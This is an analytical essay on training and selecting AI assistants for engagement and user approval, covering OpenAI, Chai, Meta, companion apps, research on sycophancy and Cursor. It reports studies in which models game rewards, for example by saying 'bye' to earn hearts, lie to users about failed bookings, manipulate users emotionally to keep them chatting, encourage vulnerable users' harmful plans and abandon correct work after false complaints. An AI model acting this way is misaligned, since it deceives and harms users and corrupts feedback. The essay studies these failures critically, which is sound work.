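OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In September 2025 OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October it added a section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the September section as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

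This commitment would rule out training ChatGPT to drag out a conversation for its own sake. But someone at OpenAI has to decide which time is beneficial, and if they judge that by whether people return, the rule depends on the same proxy as before. The commitment also concerns how OpenAI optimizes the model's responses, and OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product. A manager could therefore pursue a 5% increase in daily users through reminders or new features without obviously breaking the commitment.

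OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the document, partly because training can produce behavior that nobody intended. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". On Facebook, a post with that wording might count as engagement bait. OpenAI did not explain what caused the phrasing, so the update is not evidence that a usage metric was responsible. It does show that a chatbot can start using clickbait techniques after its maker has adopted a rule against optimizing for wasted time.

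### Does coming back show that ChatGPT is useful?

OpenAI has a better case for relying on return visits than a social media company does. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a large study of consumer use from September 2025, reports that most conversations concern everyday tasks. People can often tell whether an email reads well or a recipe works, and if ChatGPT keeps failing them, they can easily switch to a competitor. Subscribers also have to keep paying. OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its interests with theirs, because people who benefit will want ChatGPT to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term.

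OpenAI also reported in June 2026 that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks the longer they have had it. Compulsion is a poor explanation for someone who started with recipes and now also asks about taxes, though it might explain why someone returns to the same conversation every night. People decide whether to return after the pleasure of a compliment has worn off, so return visits should correct some of the errors in thumbs ratings.

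Daily return favored HH, the sycophantic model, just as the ratings did. Retention over a year might have given a different result, because HH might eventually have driven people away, as extra notifications did on Facebook. OpenAI withdrew HH too soon to find out. But a company that releases a new model every few months can't wait a year to choose one, so it will use the short-term measure, which failed here.

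One of the people who fought to keep GPT-4o told Altman on Reddit that the strong bonds users had formed with the model should count as "a measure of success". That may be right for some users, since a clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated people could benefit from practicing their social skills on a friendly chatbot. However, when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, but it does mean that frequent visits are not a sign that someone is doing well.

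Return rates are also nearly useless for detecting rare harm. If all the users with signs of heightened attachment stopped using ChatGPT, it would lose 0.15% of its weekly users, which nobody would notice in a product growing by 10% a month. If a new model made the same people more dependent and they came back more often, the metric would rise slightly. This may be why a safer model could disappoint Turley's team: most users never have a crisis, so better handling of crises gives them no new reason to visit. (Competition is another explanation, since Google's app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in the app store a few weeks after GPT-5 came out.)

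For an agent, daily use can fall because the product has improved. OpenAI says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and that its agent can book a doctor's appointment while the user is elsewhere. Someone who used to run errands one at a time over five days, and now hands them all over on Monday, is missing from the daily count on the other four. Weekly return and subscription renewals would still count this person as a satisfied customer, so they are safer measures for an agent than daily use. OpenAI could test its argument by comparing how often people return when their tasks succeed and when they fail. If people return just as often after a failure, to try again or to repair the damage, then return visits do not measure usefulness.

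## Meta's assistant: choosing models by whether people come back

In an A/B test like the one HH won, a company has to give a model to users before it can learn whether they come back. It can get an earlier indication by training software to predict users' reactions from their conversations. Chai Research, a companion-chatbot company, used such predictions in 2023 to choose individual replies, and Meta now uses them to choose which versions of an assistant to test on users.

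### Chai picks the most engaging of four replies

Chai's app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained small language models to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot, which Chai left unchanged, wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The best of these models made conversations up to 70% longer.

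Chai also tried other predictions, such as whether the user would press the button that asks for a different reply. It gave separate groups of new users each version for 30 days and compared them with users whose chatbot had no scoring model:

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
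| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of every 1,000 new users were still active on day 30 without the scoring model, about 130 would have been with the best version. The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. People ask for a different reply when they dislike the one they got, so avoiding such replies probably improved the product a little, which favors retention over conversation length as a metric. However, the margins of error are about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain.

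Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating talk for longer and come back, and they treated longer conversations and return visits as the goal. They did not check whether users were better off. Ratings were little help because 84% were the maximum four stars. A scoring model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

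### Companion apps that make it hard to leave

A chatbot can also lengthen a conversation by pressuring or tempting the user to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations and then sent a goodbye in each. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used these tactics.

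The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and said goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral farewell, and 3.6 when the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. Curiosity explained much of this increase, and anger explained some of the extra messages that other tactics produced. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the extra messages would be the items a user goes through after the reflective side has lost interest.

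A company that tracked retention instead might miss some of the damage. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. A neutral farewell scored 46. A chatbot that grabbed the user's arm scored 74, and one that begged the user to stay scored 70, but the "one more thing" teaser scored 43. These ratings reflect intentions about an imaginary app. If real users behave similarly, a retention metric would discourage clinginess but not teasers. OpenAI later had to reduce such teasers in one of its models.

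De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the tactics came from optimization, developers' instructions or something the models learned in training. Chai, which had published its method for selecting engaging replies, had the lowest rate of the five, so the audit is not evidence that selecting for engagement produced the tactics.

### A Meta model that learned to say "bye"

Before its work on return visits, Meta tried using as a signal the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can put on messages. Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. People who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict hearts and used it in two ways.

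Across ten finished models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the predicted rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates in live A/B tests. Meta then used the same prediction as part of the reward signal in training. With a small weight on the prediction, hearts rose by 9.7% and a separate helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times that weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%.

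The more heavily trained model also began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying "bye" in several replies in a row. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so farewells had become an easy way to raise the score. A reward for longer conversations would have discouraged them.

Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but training for hearts still reduced helpfulness, partly because effort put into one reward leaves less for the others. Two metrics that are positively correlated before optimization may therefore not both rise. They also warned that retention, a long-term outcome, is harder to predict than hearts.

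### Predicting return visits without users

Meta has since built a system that predicts engagement from return visits. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on a deployed assistant that uses tools and holds long conversations. An A/B test of this assistant takes seven days, and Meta can test only a handful of the versions its teams would like to compare. The paper does not name the assistant or connect its results to Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August 2026. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up Muse accounts.

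First, Meta trained a classifier on logged conversations to estimate how likely a user is to return, given the conversation and the assistant's reply. A user counted as returning if they started a new session within six hours of the end of the current one.

Meta then gives every version of the assistant the same 4,832 test cases. Each is a real conversation that stops at a user's message, and the assistant writes the next reply. Meta uses a language model to find moments where a strong and a weak assistant would probably respond differently, such as planning a project rather than exchanging greetings. The classifier scores all the replies, and Meta subtracts the current version's average score from the new version's.

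This difference is a poor guide to how much engagement will change, so Meta's last step is to convert it into a forecast. Meta compared past score differences with the engagement changes measured in A/B tests and fitted a formula with four inputs. One is the classifier's score difference, and another is a label for whether the new model's capability tier is higher than, lower than or the same as the current model's. Li and colleagues do not list the other two, but judging by the supplement, they seem to describe the formatting and length of the replies.

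Finally, Meta repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the test cases to see how much the forecast depends on which cases it used. If the resulting range includes zero, the system makes no prediction. Otherwise, it predicts either a rise or a fall in engagement. Meta uses the forecasts to decide which training checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) to A/B test and which system prompts to promote.

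### How often the forecasts were right

Li and colleagues checked the system against 489 comparisons from 27 A/B experiments. The first 286 included data that Meta had used to build it, so they are a weak test. After fixing the formula, Meta applied it to 90 comparisons from five new experiments and then to 113 from eight more. For those last 113, the results were:

| | Classifier score alone | Full formula |
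|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear change in the A/B test | 17 | 17 |

The A/B tests found a clear rise or fall in 68 of the 113 comparisons. Precision is the share of calls that were correct, which for the full formula is 58/75, or 77.3%. Recall is the share of clear changes that the system correctly predicted, 58/68, or 85.3%. A system could get high precision by making only a few safe calls, or high recall by making a call every time. F1 combines the two so that both have to be high:

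F1 = 2 × correct calls / (calls made + clear changes) = 2 × 58/(75 + 68) = 81.1%

For the classifier alone it is 2 × 24/(72 + 68), or 34.3%.

The 113 comparisons are less evidence than they seem, because many of them share a version. The five largest experiments have 36, 28, 21, 15 and 10 comparisons, which are the numbers of possible pairs among nine, eight, seven, six and five versions. If that is how they arose, the comparisons involve only about 40 versions. F1 also varied between experiments, and was 51.6% in the largest and 93.8% in the third largest. Weighting the eight experiments equally gives an average F1 of 63.0% for the full formula and 16.0% for the classifier.

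Meta made each forecast before the experiment it predicted, so the formula could not have been fitted to that experiment's results. But Li and colleagues chose how to analyze the forecasts after the results were known, including whether to report comparisons within and between capability tiers separately.

### Why the classifier pointed the wrong way

The classifier made 32 calls on pairs of models from different capability tiers, and 31 were in the wrong direction. These were its only wrong-direction calls. The same problem had appeared in the preceding batch, where the classifier scored the new version clearly higher in all 22 comparisons between tiers, but engagement then fell each time.

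The tier label corrected this. The formula included an adjustment, learned from earlier experiments, for how engagement tends to change when the tier changes. In these cases the adjustment was large enough to reverse the classifier's prediction. Without the label, the formula would have got all 22 directions wrong. It would have got them all right with the label and no classifier, so the classifier contributed nothing to the most impressive part of the result.

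Li and colleagues do not explain why the classifier gave higher scores to the models that people returned to less. The older data, which include 75 comparisons between tiers, contain a clue. On the eight comparisons where the classifier predicted the largest gains, it made seven calls and got none right, with six in the wrong direction. On the other 67, it made 57 calls and all were right. The 22 later cases all lay in the range where it had already failed. This looks like the extremal case of Goodhart's law. A team that picked the versions with the highest classifier scores would have picked from that range. However, the eight comparisons may involve only two or three unusual models.

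The tier label can't help Meta choose between two versions in the same tier, and most checkpoint and prompt decisions are between such versions. For the 78 same-tier comparisons among the last 113, F1 was 66.7% with the full formula and 63.0% with the classifier alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula did worse in the previous batch, where the A/B tests found no clear change for any of its 12 same-tier calls. Over both batches, 25 of 54 same-tier calls were correct and none was in the wrong direction. So the system is a moderately useful filter for Meta's everyday decisions, and the jump from 34% to 81% mostly reflects comparisons between versions in different tiers.

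It still predicted engagement better than the other automated checks in use at Meta. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, it reached an F1 of 72.4%, against 46.7% for the best of five alternatives, which included AI judges and rule-based checks. If some of those alternatives judge the quality of answers, their poor match with engagement could mean that better answers do not reliably bring people back within a week, rather than that the checks are faulty.

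### What Meta's safeguards cover

Li and colleagues write that the optimization target "is not user welfare" and that tuning toward it can reward needlessly long interactions. They also write that the six-hour label cannot show whether people returned because the assistant was useful or because it was not. They say that Meta does not train the assistant on the classifier's score, and that it bases launch decisions on randomized experiments and human review.

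The six-hour label can favor the worse version of an assistant that carries out tasks. Suppose version A books the right train for 90 of 100 users and version B for 70. If 20% of users with a correct ticket return within six hours for something else, and 60% of those with a wrong ticket return to fix it, version A gets 18 + 6 = 24 return visits and version B gets 14 + 18 = 32. A classifier that had learned this pattern would score version B higher, even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

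Calibrating against seven-day engagement may correct some of this, if people who get the wrong tickets stop using the assistant within the week. It won't correct for errors that people notice later, or for cases where they have no convenient alternative.

The randomized experiments are a weaker safeguard than they sound because here they also measure engagement. They can show that a forecast about return visits was wrong, but a version that brings people back by making mistakes would pass both the forecast and the experiment. Catching such a version would then depend on human review, and OpenAI launched HH despite staff doubts. The paper does not describe how Meta's reviewers work or how often they overrule a good engagement result.

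### Choosing the best of ten

Keeping the classifier out of training rules out the kind of reward hacking that produced the repeated farewells, but choosing the highest-scoring version still optimizes for the score. Chai, for example, made conversations another 13.6% longer by using its scoring model to pick from 16 replies instead of four, without changing the chatbot or the scoring model.

Suppose a company has ten versions whose scores on the metric follow a bell curve, and that the scores are independent of each other. On average, the best of the ten scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If welfare rises or falls in a straight line with the metric, the expected change in welfare is the correlation between the two, written ρ, multiplied by that lead:

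expected welfare change = ρ × 1.54

With a correlation of 0.3, the winner is better for users than the average version by 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.2, it is worse by 0.31. The advantage grows with the number of versions, though more and more slowly:

| Versions to choose from | Lead on the metric | Welfare if ρ = 0.3 | Welfare if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.17 | −0.11 |
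| 10 | 1.54 | +0.46 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 | −0.50 |

These standard deviations measure how much the versions differ from each other, so the practical effect may be small. Suppose return rates average 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the share of tasks done correctly averages 80% with a standard deviation of two points. The winner would then have a return rate of about 51.5%. It would do 80.9% of tasks correctly if the correlation is 0.3, and 79.4% if it is −0.2. Nobody would notice either change in a single release. If the company made this choice six times in a row, each time from ten new versions that vary as much around the last winner, return rates would reach about 59%, and the share of tasks done correctly would rise to 85.5% or fall to 76.3%, depending on the correlation.

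These are averages, and even with a correlation of 0.3, the winning version would be worse for users than the average version about a third of the time. The correlation is also unlikely to stay the same over six rounds, because a company would probably run out of honest ways to bring people back before it ran out of other ways.

A forecast made without users is less accurate than an A/B test, which weakens the selection. If the forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with the true return rate, and is related to welfare only through that rate, the changes for ten versions shrink to +0.28 and −0.18. But because it needs no users, a company can screen a hundred versions where it could previously test ten. A more accurate forecast helps users if welfare rises with return visits, and hurts them more if welfare falls as return visits rise.

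Companies do choose from many versions. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) before it released its Llama 4 models. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points. Some of such a lead is luck and would disappear if visitors rated the winner again. This is the regressional case of Goodhart's law.

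Neither Chai nor Meta has published the correlation across model versions between how often users return and how much they benefit, which determines whether selecting models by return rate helps or harms users. There are reasons to expect a positive correlation for a task assistant, since people tend to abandon tools that fail them, and Chai's users came back more when it avoided replies they disliked. Meta could estimate the correlation by measuring, for every version in its A/B tests, how many tasks the assistant completed correctly or how satisfied users were a week later. Distinguishing an observed correlation of 0.3 from zero would take about 44 versions, roughly as many as the last eight experiments seem to have included, while a correlation of −0.2 would take about 97.

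## Assistants trained on user approval in controlled experiments

Accounts of ChatGPT's April 2025 update leave the effect of training on user approval unclear, but researchers can isolate it by training smaller models themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage users' addictions.

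### Training on simulated thumbs

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Some users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling. Others asked whether to try something harmful, raised a political question or wanted to book a ticket. Training went in rounds:

1. The chatbot held a batch of conversations.
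2. A language model put itself in the user's place and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and dropped the rest. Out of 160 conversations, that leaves ten of each.
4. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. The new version then began the next round.

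The chatbot had no examples of harmful behavior to copy, so it could find better-rated replies only through random variation in its own writing. The best-rated replies often went against its safety training, but it still learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. When a pharmacist said they were thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, one trained version called the plan "clever". Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest about three times the size of the Llama model, changed in the same way.

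### The booking assistant that hid its failures

The booking assistant had a tool for flights, hotels, restaurants and events. One user wanted tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary, and the tool returned a database error. An honest assistant would have reported the error, but users tended to give such reports low ratings, and they couldn't see the tool's output. The assistant learned three ways to avoid reporting the error. It claimed that the booking had gone through, tried to talk the user out of the trip (for instance, by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather), or asked for more details as if it had never used the tool.

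Williams and colleagues designed the experiment to reward lying. The tool failed in every conversation. They told the assistant that users would not know about an error unless it told them, and they included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors" in the instructions for the simulated user's ratings. Every conversation ended before the user would have arrived at the theater without a ticket. The experiment therefore can't show how often a real booking agent would lie.

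Still, people who hand a task to an agent often see only its report of the work, and they may rate the report before they find out whether it is true. Such a rating rewards a convincing false report as much as an accurate one. A model trained only on the conversations about harmful choices also lied about bookings, even though it had not been rewarded for lying about them.

### The 2% who reward bad advice

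Most people with a gambling problem would presumably not approve of a therapist who encouraged it. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful plans. Each conversation opened with a profile of the user, similar to the notes a chatbot's memory feature might store. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent.

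When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give nearly everyone else proper advice. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers replaced personality traits such as "gullible" with a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned the distinction even faster. They also gave both kinds the same opening message, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

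Tests that report averages would probably miss this. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. It would look slightly better in an A/B test, because a small group of users rated it higher and the rest rated it the same.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They did improve the benchmark scores, which would have given a developer more confidence in a model that was about as harmful as before. Second, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking task it stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from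 booking at all. The filter's input included the tool's errors and instructions to treat hiding them as deception, yet it often failed to detect this subtler tactic.

### When optimizing a reward increases agreement

Much as Meta did with hearts, companies usually train a reward model to predict people's preferences and then optimize the assistant against it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it makes an assistant agree more often with a user's false belief. In their idealized model, training changes the probability of each possible answer like this, after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

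new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimization. Each answer either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among answers that agree than among those that correct. If β is small, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. If β is large, the outcome depends on the few answers with the highest rewards.

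Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds. Before training, the assistant corrects the user in 70% of its answers, agrees curtly in 25%, and agrees while praising the user's good sense in 5%. The reward model gives these answers 1, 0 and 2 points. Correcting answers average 1 point and agreeing ones only 0.33, so the reward seems to favor accuracy, and with β = 1 agreement does fall, from 30% to 25%. With β = 3, however, the calculation is:

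- correcting: 0.70 × e³ = 14.1
- curt agreement: 0.25 × e⁰ = 0.25
- agreement with praise: 0.05 × e⁶ = 20.2

Agreement now makes up 20.4 of 34.5, or 59%. An engineer who compared average rewards, or tried only gentle training, would have expected the opposite. This is the extremal case of Goodhart's law, and it occurs even though the reward model scores most answers correctly.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses led to more agreement on those questions as the number of responses grew,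 and less on the rest. So training on preferences should make an assistant more accurate on many questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 points would hold agreement at 30%. But the developer would need software that reliably recognizes agreement, including implied agreement, and an assistant in training might learn to get around that software. They worked out the penalty mathematically and did not train an assistant with it.

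They conjecture that bias toward agreement will be greater when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. Thumbs ratings in a product come from the person who asked, whereas companies that hire raters can have someone else judge the answers. No experiment has tested this conjecture yet.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer to be agreed with, and models trained on their preferences learn to agree. For example, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it "a predictable failure mode" of such training. If so, sycophancy should rise sharply when a developer trains a model on preferences.

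Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three model families whose developers publish the versions from each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). One benchmark counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a math or medical question when the user objects. A second counts how often it sides with the user's opinions, and a third counts how often it flatters or fails to challenge people who want personal advice. The table shows the scores before and after preference training, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

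| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters advice-seekers | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

In every case, the model already had at least 92% of its later score before preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four. The biggest late increase came in a further stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify, rather than answers people approved of. In that stage, OLMo 3's score for siding with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5.

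This seriously weakens the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. It doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose theory predicts when agreement will rise but not that the rise must be large. In all three families, the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. But the models had picked up most of their sycophancy before preference training, and fine-tuning had used 7 to 43 times as many examples.

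Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. The fine-tuned models are also much smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

The study also used fixed collections of compared answers rather than live user ratings, and nobody rated their own conversation. A fixed collection can't reward a trick that the model discovers during training. In the loop that Williams and colleagues built, users rated each new version's behavior, so a lie that earned good ratings in one round became more common in the next. A company that keeps retraining on new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has the same kind of loop, and the results for SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu provide little evidence about its effects.

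### Agents that give in to false claims

A chatbot that gives in to a mistaken user gives a bad answer, but an agent that does so may undo good work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent has done something correctly and then receives a false complaint about it. In one, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The agent can't open the provider's dashboard, which has the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the setting alone and ask for evidence. An agent given this task recognized that removing the setting would break secure connections to the site, but removed it anyway.

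The researchers tested 14 recent models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest rate of damage, harming correct work in 60% of its runs. Stronger models often damaged their work after finding the evidence that supported it. The measurement of harm is solid because the researchers replayed later events, such as 60 attempted connections to the website, and counted failures. But a run counts as damaged if even one event fails, and the researchers deliberately chose complaints that the agent could not check. Many real complaints are checkable, and many are true, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often agents damage work in ordinary use.

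Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, studied agents that answer financial questions by searching company filings. They tried open disagreement from the user, and also invented user preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. Averaging the results for their eight models on the harder of two benchmarks gives:

| What the agent received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
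| Only the question | 52% |
| User says the answer is wrong | 44% |
| User says it is wrong and proposes another | 37% |
| Conflicting preferences, in the prompt | 32% |
| Conflicting preferences, from a memory tool | 37% |

The paper describes the losses from disagreement as low to modest, but a user who proposes a wrong answer lowers these agents' scores by about 15 points, as much as conflicting preferences from a memory tool do. The effect also varied widely between models. When users proposed another answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 67% to 69%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 62% to 36%. The memory results matter most for products that store information about their users. Four of the eight models failed to mention the influence of the stored preferences in at least 95% of their wrong answers, so users would usually have had no warning.

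*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports that pushback reduced accuracy by 6.3 points. This is weak evidence about agents because the six models tested were older ones that used no tools and only judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since the models gave up a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. That should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, unless their initial answers in those trials happened to be much more accurate.

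None of these researchers compared agents before and after training on user approval, so they can't say whether that training caused the behavior. Some of it may be credulity. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models shift toward an answer asserted in the prompt whether or not it is presented as the user's belief, and when a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents false tool results. When the tool was web search, the agents adopted the false results 68% of the time on average, even though search engines don't rate agents' responses. If agents damage good work because they believe whatever they read, a company could drop user ratings from training and still have the problem.

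### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

The booking assistant that lied was trained on a language model's predictions of what people would like. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such predictions are. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, dealing with the same agent that usually serves simulated customers. Their behavior was then compared with that of 31 simulators. On a 0 to 100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Simulated customers were too cooperative and rated the agent too highly. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where a person would have objected.

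The generous ratings would not have distorted the experiments by Williams and colleagues much, because training depended only on how the conversations ranked against each other. The missing objections are a bigger concern. A real customer might ask for a confirmation number, and then a false booking would earn a thumbs-down. The simulators were also prompted language models, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) finds that ratings from such simulators track human ratings less closely than ratings from models trained to simulate users. Williams and colleagues also made assumptions about how strongly users dislike hearing about errors and how many want support for a harmful plan.

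Even so, approval-based training can in principle teach an agent to deceive its users if, when they rate, they can't tell that a report of success is false and they rate it above an honest report of failure. The result with 2% of users shows that a minority could be harmed even if most people rated sensibly. But a company can't learn from simulations how many of its own users would reward bad behavior, or whether complaints and refunds would expose the problem first. There is some evidence of deception with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about wrong answers to factual and coding questions.

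Zhou and colleagues' results also complicate the obvious alternative of rewarding agents for completed tasks. The benchmark they used automatically checks whether the airline's or shop's database ends up in the right state. The results of this check were largely unrelated to people's ratings of the agent, although audits have since found errors in some of the tasks. A customer may like an agent that booked the wrong flight and dislike one that correctly refused a refund, so a company that tracks only task completion or only user ratings learns little about the other.

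Developers of chatbots with real users have run into similar biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward. As with the hearts on Meta AI, users often gave the thumbs-up to the flattery and pleasantries at the end of a conversation. They also tended to give it to the final, concrete answer and not to the clarifying questions, so the predictions favored long answers over questions. The developers kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. In an agent, the same bias would favor buying a ticket for a guessed date over asking the user which date they meant.

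## Cursor: a coding agent trained on what its users do next

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A programmer describes a change, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. Real programmers remove bad code or complain about it, whereas simulated users tend to let an agent's mistakes pass. Cursor uses the programmers' reactions to help train new versions of its own model, which it can release within hours.

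Cursor published its training method before it was sold to SpaceX. The company announced in August that the sale was complete (Cursor, 2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the editor is now called Grok Build but keeps the software that connects models to a user's files and tools.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a small model that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average:

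0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Composer, the larger model behind Cursor's agent, does whole tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on users' reactions:

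1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint and logs how they respond, collecting billions of tokens of text and code.
2. Software turns the responses into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts the model toward the behavior that earned higher rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its own tests to make sure that it has not become significantly worse at anything they cover.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

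The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that users are reacting to the same version that Cursor is training, or nearly so. Training on reactions to an older version would make Cursor more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

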